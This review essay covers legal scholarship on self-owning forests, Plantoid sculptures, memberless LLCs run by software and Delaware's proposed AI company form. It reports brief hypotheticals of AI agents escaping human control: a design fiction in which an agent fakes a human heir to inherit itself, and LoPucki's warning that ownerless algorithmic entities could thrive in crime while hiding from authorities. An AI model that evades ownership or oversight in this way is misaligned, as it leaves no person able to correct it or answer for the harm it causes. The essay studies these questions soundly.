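Legal citations of terra0 appear to be few. Writing about art has done more to bring it into discussions of environmental personhood, the legal status that gives a river or forest its own rights. Ward (2023), in *The art of environmental personhood and the possibility of environmental statehood*, uses terra0 as a case study. Ward places artworks on a scale from those that make a small natural process noticeable, such as an installation that taps on a wall when bacteria in mud generate enough voltage, to those that present a whole ecosystem as a person, such as terra0. For legal purposes, terra0 is only a thought experiment, and legal systems will probably decide whether a forest can be a person.

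The white paper refers to the Whanganui River in New Zealand as an inspiration, according to Ward. Ward credits "the New Zealand courts" with recognising the river, but Parliament made it a legal person through the Te Awa Tupua Act in 2017, which put into effect a 2014 settlement between the government and the Whanganui Māori. Courts have taken this step in other countries, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did for the Atrato River. Ward also lists terra0 among the works that the 2017 Act inspired, although the white paper came out in May 2016, before the river was a legal person.

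People also act for the Whanganui River. Jefferson, Macpherson and Moe (2023), in *Experiments with the Extension of Legal Personality to Ecosystems and Beyond-Human Organisms*, describe an office called Te Pou Tupua, made up of two people who must protect the river's health and well-being. The Whanganui iwi (tribe) nominates one and the Crown nominates the other.

The Act gave the river title to the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned. It left private property rights alone and created no new property in the water or the fish. Suhrkamp's *Nature's Rights* goes further than the Act, saying that "the river belongs to itself" and has property rights in its fish, plants, water and soil.

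Te Urewera, a largely forested former national park in New Zealand, is a closer match for terra0. A 2014 Act made it a legal person and gave it title to the land. Jefferson and colleagues explain that the Tūhoe iwi appoints six members of its board and government ministers appoint three. When terra0 proposed a self-owning forest, Te Urewera had already owned itself for almost two years, without needing a blockchain or timber sales to fund itself.

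These cases give little support to terra0's route to ownership. Parliament granted personhood and title together, and people kept control as guardians. In the terra0 white paper, the forest controls money first, and property rights and personhood are expected to follow. Private groups can't easily copy Parliament's method either. Jefferson and colleagues point out that anyone in New Zealand can register a company online within an hour, with a name, a share, a shareholder and a director. No country has a comparable procedure for registering a forest or a river as a person.

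The purposes differ too. The Whanganui settlement grew out of Māori claims, and Māori may regard a river as an ancestor. The 2016 forest was a simple system for testing a self-sustaining smart contract. Seidler and colleagues stressed at the time, through Hampshire, that "it is not a nature preservation project". Their later work on stewardship is closer in spirit to the Whanganui settlement.

Hoops (2022), in *What If the Black Forest Owned Itself?*, argues that under German constitutional property law, natural entities that owned themselves would have many ways to resist human interference. Anyone whose activity harmed a self-owning forest would need a legislative basis for it. A smart contract that only controls a forest's income would not provide this protection, because it comes with ownership.

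### Agents that choose their own actions

Recent citations are scarce. One work that cites both projects is *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of design fiction written as an Ethereum standard dated 2035. The standard requires every AI agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. An appendix describes Plantoid and terra0 as "blockchain lifeform art", and the work presents itself as a continuation of that art in another medium. It draws no legal conclusion from either project, but the agents it describes show the limits of the comparison with Plantoid.

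Their real example is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose AI agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successor agents. The agents run on secure hardware, where each can generate a secret key that nobody can extract, not even the person who launched the agent. The early bitcoin Plantoids had no comparable protection for their keys.

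Hu and Fangting compare an agent whose owner has died to a feral animal. The law holds owners responsible for their domesticated animals, but nobody is responsible for feral ones. An agent without an owner could likewise go on trading and hiring with nobody responsible for it, and its behaviour could drift as its models change and its memory grows. In the last stage of their fiction, an agent sets up an empty DAO and a fake human heir, and so inherits itself. A Plantoid could not change its behaviour or arrange its own inheritance in this way. If De Filippi died, its motors would eventually seize up, but its contract would go on processing donations exactly as before.

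The two projects are most informative about money. They raise the question of what a creditor or a court can do when code controls the funds and no person has the key, and that question is the same whether the code follows a fixed rule or an AI model's decision. They help much less in working out who is to blame when an AI agent causes harm. If a Plantoid hires a fraudster, the donors chose that artist, and De Filippi or another artist wrote the rules of the vote. If an AI agent finds the fraudster, negotiates the fee and pays it, no person chose the fraudster, and a court would have to ask whether the person who launched the agent should have foreseen it. The newer Plantoids aren't examples of this either, since their AI models write the poems but don't decide how to spend the money.

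Reyes's argument for full personhood does not apply to such an agent either. She would give Distributed Business Entities more rights because people use them to act together, as Plantoid's donors do when they vote. An agent that directs itself after its owner dies does not carry out any group's decisions. On her spectrum it would belong with the Autonomous Entities, whose limited personhood is meant to protect people from them.

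## Whether the law lets an AI system hold assets without an owner

Suppose an AI agent writes a newsletter, sells it for cryptocurrency and pays for its own server. Only the software can use the wallet's key, and nobody has claimed to own the wallet. Like a Plantoid's contract, the software controls the money but has no legal title to it. Somebody else may still own it. If the agent's creator has died, the heirs may own the money without knowing. If there are no heirs, most legal systems pass a dead person's property to the state.

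Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that who owns an AI agent and its assets depends on whether anyone can trace the agent to its creator. If so, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. Under this rule, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest belongs to the owner of the principal. The creator would likewise own the agent, its earnings and any further agents it produced. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when software creates agents without instructions, no one owns them. Fagan replies that companies will invest less in such software if they can't keep what it produces.

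If nobody can trace the agent, its ownership would depend on where it runs. An agent on a server that only one firm uses would belong to that firm. An agent on a commercial cloud service would belong to whoever first broke its encryption and took control of it, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. The cloud company would have no special claim, since it has no more control over the encrypted program than anyone else.

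Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever captures or eliminates agents that would do harm or would cost more to capture than they are worth. Declaring these agents state property would not help, because the state would still have to catch them and would have no competition to make it act quickly. Bounties would first require a change in American law, which now punishes people who break into computers without permission.

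Fagan worries mainly about tax. An ownerless program that prepared tax returns could undercut competitors that pay tax on their profits, and owners might hide their connection to a program while collecting its income. Making the program a legal person wouldn't solve this, because it could hide its income in untraceable programs of its own.

The bounty works for an agent that somebody can capture, but not for money in a smart contract that gives nobody special powers. The code is public, so there is nothing to decrypt, and a court could award title to the funds without enabling the winner to spend them. In any case, a Plantoid is traceable. Its creator, De Filippi, is well known, so accession would point to her as the owner of the code, although she has said she does not own it.

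### A company that takes orders from software

All of Fagan's rules end with a person or company as the owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to avoid this with a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC are its members, and they are not normally liable for its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

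1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which binds the company to act as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the hardware and any rights in the software to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves a memberless LLC.

The company is a legal person from the start, like the Personless Corporation in Dan-Cohen's story, so it can own property while the software, which never becomes a legal person, decides what to do with it. An LLC would suit this arrangement better than an ordinary American corporation, whose directors must be human beings, because LLC law leaves most questions of internal governance to the operating agreement.

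The obvious obstacle is that an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form. Bayern argues that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. The Act's list of dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change includes a court's power to dissolve a company for illegal conduct, but not the 90-day rule. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with 90 years. New York gives a memberless LLC 180 days, "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

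Even after dissolution, the company can still sue, collect debts and sell assets while it winds up, which sometimes takes years.

### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks the law does not let an AI system hold assets without an owner. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argues that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also argues that LLC statutes assume human beings are ultimately in charge, and that a court would reject Bayern's reading as absurd.

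Bayern answers that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for a period when a company has no members. Several states also let people form "shelf" companies without members and keep them until a buyer needs one.

Bayern has the better argument about the wording of the rules, but shelf companies and grace periods don't show that any legislature meant to allow a permanently memberless company. A shelf company lacks members only until the first one joins, and a grace period gives people time to find a new one. Bayern accepts that shelf companies differ from companies run by software. A judge who looked at the purpose of the rules could side with Scherer without misreading the text.

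Bayern also doubts that the question would reach a judge in such a simple form. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the house is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours discover who is behind the company. It is hard to see what claim the neighbours would have, or why the seller should get the house back and keep the money. This is a good reason to leave completed deals in place, but a weaker reason to let the company continue, because a court could uphold the purchase and still order the company to wind up.

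If courts insisted on members, founders could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or they could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no every time. Only one state would have to accept a memberless LLC, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

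No court is known to have decided the point, and Fagan still treats it as uncertain. He thinks existing law probably prohibits companies with no people in charge, but that an LLC has a better chance of being allowed than a corporation or a partnership.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that Bayern's method works and finds that alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki uses the title's term for legal entities with no human controllers and says they will probably do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. Fear of prison may keep a human boss from committing a crime, but it would not deter software. A company would also give the software a respectable identity, so that it could trade and build up wealth without anyone knowing what was running it. LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend"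 on rejecting Bayern's premises.

Bayern defers discussion of the overall dangers, but notes that people already use ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. He wants lawmakers to address the abuse itself. That approach is reasonable for fraud by a company with a bank account and an office, but less so for an entity that LoPucki expects to hide from the authorities.

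### Plantoid LLC

A Plantoid is a useful test of Bayern's method because its software is simple and its problems are well known. Suppose De Filippi forms Plantoid LLC in a state that follows the uniform Act. The operating agreement removes the 90-day limit and requires the company to hire whichever artist the sculpture's Ethereum contract names as the winner. She transfers the sculpture, her copyright in the software and whatever rights she has in the donations to the company, and then withdraws from it.

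The company would have legal title to the steel and electronics, and galleries would borrow the sculpture from it. Its title to the money already in the smart contract would be less certain, because De Filippi may not have owned that money, in which case she could not have transferred it. A notice telling visitors that they were paying the company would strengthen its title to later donations. The company could also own the next sculpture if its agreement with the winning artist provided for that.

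Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) that nobody can currently sue a robot, because robots are property. If a Plantoid belonging to the company fell on a visitor, the visitor could sue the company. An artist who won the vote but received nothing could also sue the company. The company could sue an artist who took the money and never built the sculpture, which would answer De Filippi's question about who could bring that claim.

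In practice, a person would have to handle the lawsuits. The Plantoid's code can count votes but cannot answer a court summons, and a defendant who doesn't respond usually loses by default. Bayern suggests retaining a lawyer authorized only to defend the company. To pursue the dishonest artist, the lawyer would also need authority to sue, and a person would then choose whom the company sued.

Paying a judgment would be harder. The smart contract pays only artists who win a vote, so if the injured visitor won $20,000 and nobody could change the contract, a court order could not make it pay. The company would have title to the money but no control over it, the reverse of the Plantoids' usual problem. The visitor could have the sculpture seized and sold, and might then try to collect from De Filippi personally. Courts sometimes hold founders liable for a company's debts, such as when they gave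 it far too little money at the start. For the company to pay such a judgment from these funds, the code would need a way to pay creditors from the start, and whoever could trigger such a payment would have power over the funds.

Missed paperwork might end the company sooner. An LLC needs an agent to receive legal documents, and most states require regular reports or fees. A state can dissolve a company that stops filing, and under the uniform Act the operating agreement cannot override that power. The company could pay a firm to do the filing, but only if the code released the money. terra0's forest has people to do this work because the Verein that owns the land must have a board.

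A memberless LLC could therefore own a Plantoid's assets without any human owning the LLC, if a court accepted the arrangement. The LLC would still need people to act for it, and a Plantoid's current code would not pay them.

### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home, is considering a company form designed for AI agents. A draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced it in the state legislature, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. In *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), TechSpot expects the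 bill to be introduced next year.

Under Delaware's proposal, an AI agent would run an AIC's business without routine human supervision. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but at first only within a 30-month trial. A committee including Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general and Supreme Court chief justice would supervise the trial, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*.

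An AIC would not be a self-owning entity, because it must have one member, either a person or an organisation. The member must fund the company adequately and is normally not liable for its debts. It loses that protection if it underfunds the company, uses it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or allows activities that it knew, or should have known, were outside the company's stated purpose. The bill would therefore authorise the second of Bayern's steps, management by software, but not the founder's withdrawal. Since the member can be a company, lawmakers would have to make sure that a memberless LLC from another state couldn't fill the role.

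In their Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the bill, arguing that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Neither is neutral. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm building the system, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*. Delaware also earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue.

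Critics object mostly to the protection for owners. TechSpot reports that Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker called it excessively generous. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from Delaware's governor and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. Quinn also says the bill would exempt many of the companies' filings from public records requests. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to make agents traceable, at least for an injured person who needs to know how an agent was supposed to behave.

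### States that rule out AI persons

Two other states have moved in the opposite direction. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes a 2022 Idaho law that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a similar list. North Dakota considered a ban but passed only a general definition of "person". The Idaho law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about trees that own themselves, and terra0's campaign for its tree in Pittsburgh would have no chance under that law.

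These laws probably do not block Bayern's method. They deny personhood to the AI system, but in a memberless LLC the legal person is the company, and both states still treat companies as persons. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. Still, an Idaho judge might decide that a company with no people in it is what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

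### Who pays the victims

The newest proposals for AI companies are about compensation and have little to do with freeing software from human owners. Boddy and colleagues, whose article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), compare AI agents to dogs and wolves. An agent with a known owner would wear a "digital collar", an identification system that names the person responsible. An agent with no identifiable owner could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think ownerless agents may choose to incorporate to get network access. This incentive depends on keeping out those that don't incorporate, which is difficult if they can pass for ordinary users.

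The economics may be harder still. Zucca points out in a paper presented on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create. Suppose the law requires each company to hold capital in proportion to its business, and one company holds $100,000. Its owner could divide the business among 100 companies with $1,000 each. A customer who lost $50,000 to one of them would recover $1,000 instead of the full amount.

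Zucca's other objection is that insurance works when only a few policyholders have accidents at the same time, whereas one defect could make thousands of AI companies running on the same model cause harm at once. Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if courts added together the liabilities of companies under common control, and if model developers had to pay for defects and hold the capital to do so. Memberless LLCs have no owner linking them, so courts would find the first remedy harder to apply, and the developer would often be the only party left with money.

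Others reject legal persons of this kind altogether. Hoel and Aguirre oppose both AI personhood and machine corporations in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026). Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes the political argument that rich people have long used corporate personhood to escape accountability, and that AI personhood would give them another way to do it.

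Much of this disagreement is about whether the law can give an AI entity a few legal capacities without giving it further rights. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think it can. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate to solve particular problems, so an entity might own assets and answer lawsuits without having a right to free speech. Bayern also confines his argument to these basic capacities and sets constitutional rights aside. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, is less confident that the law would keep them separate from other rights. Law develops by analogy, and American courts have already given business corporations rights such as free speech, so a lawyer could cite those rulings on behalf of an AI system.
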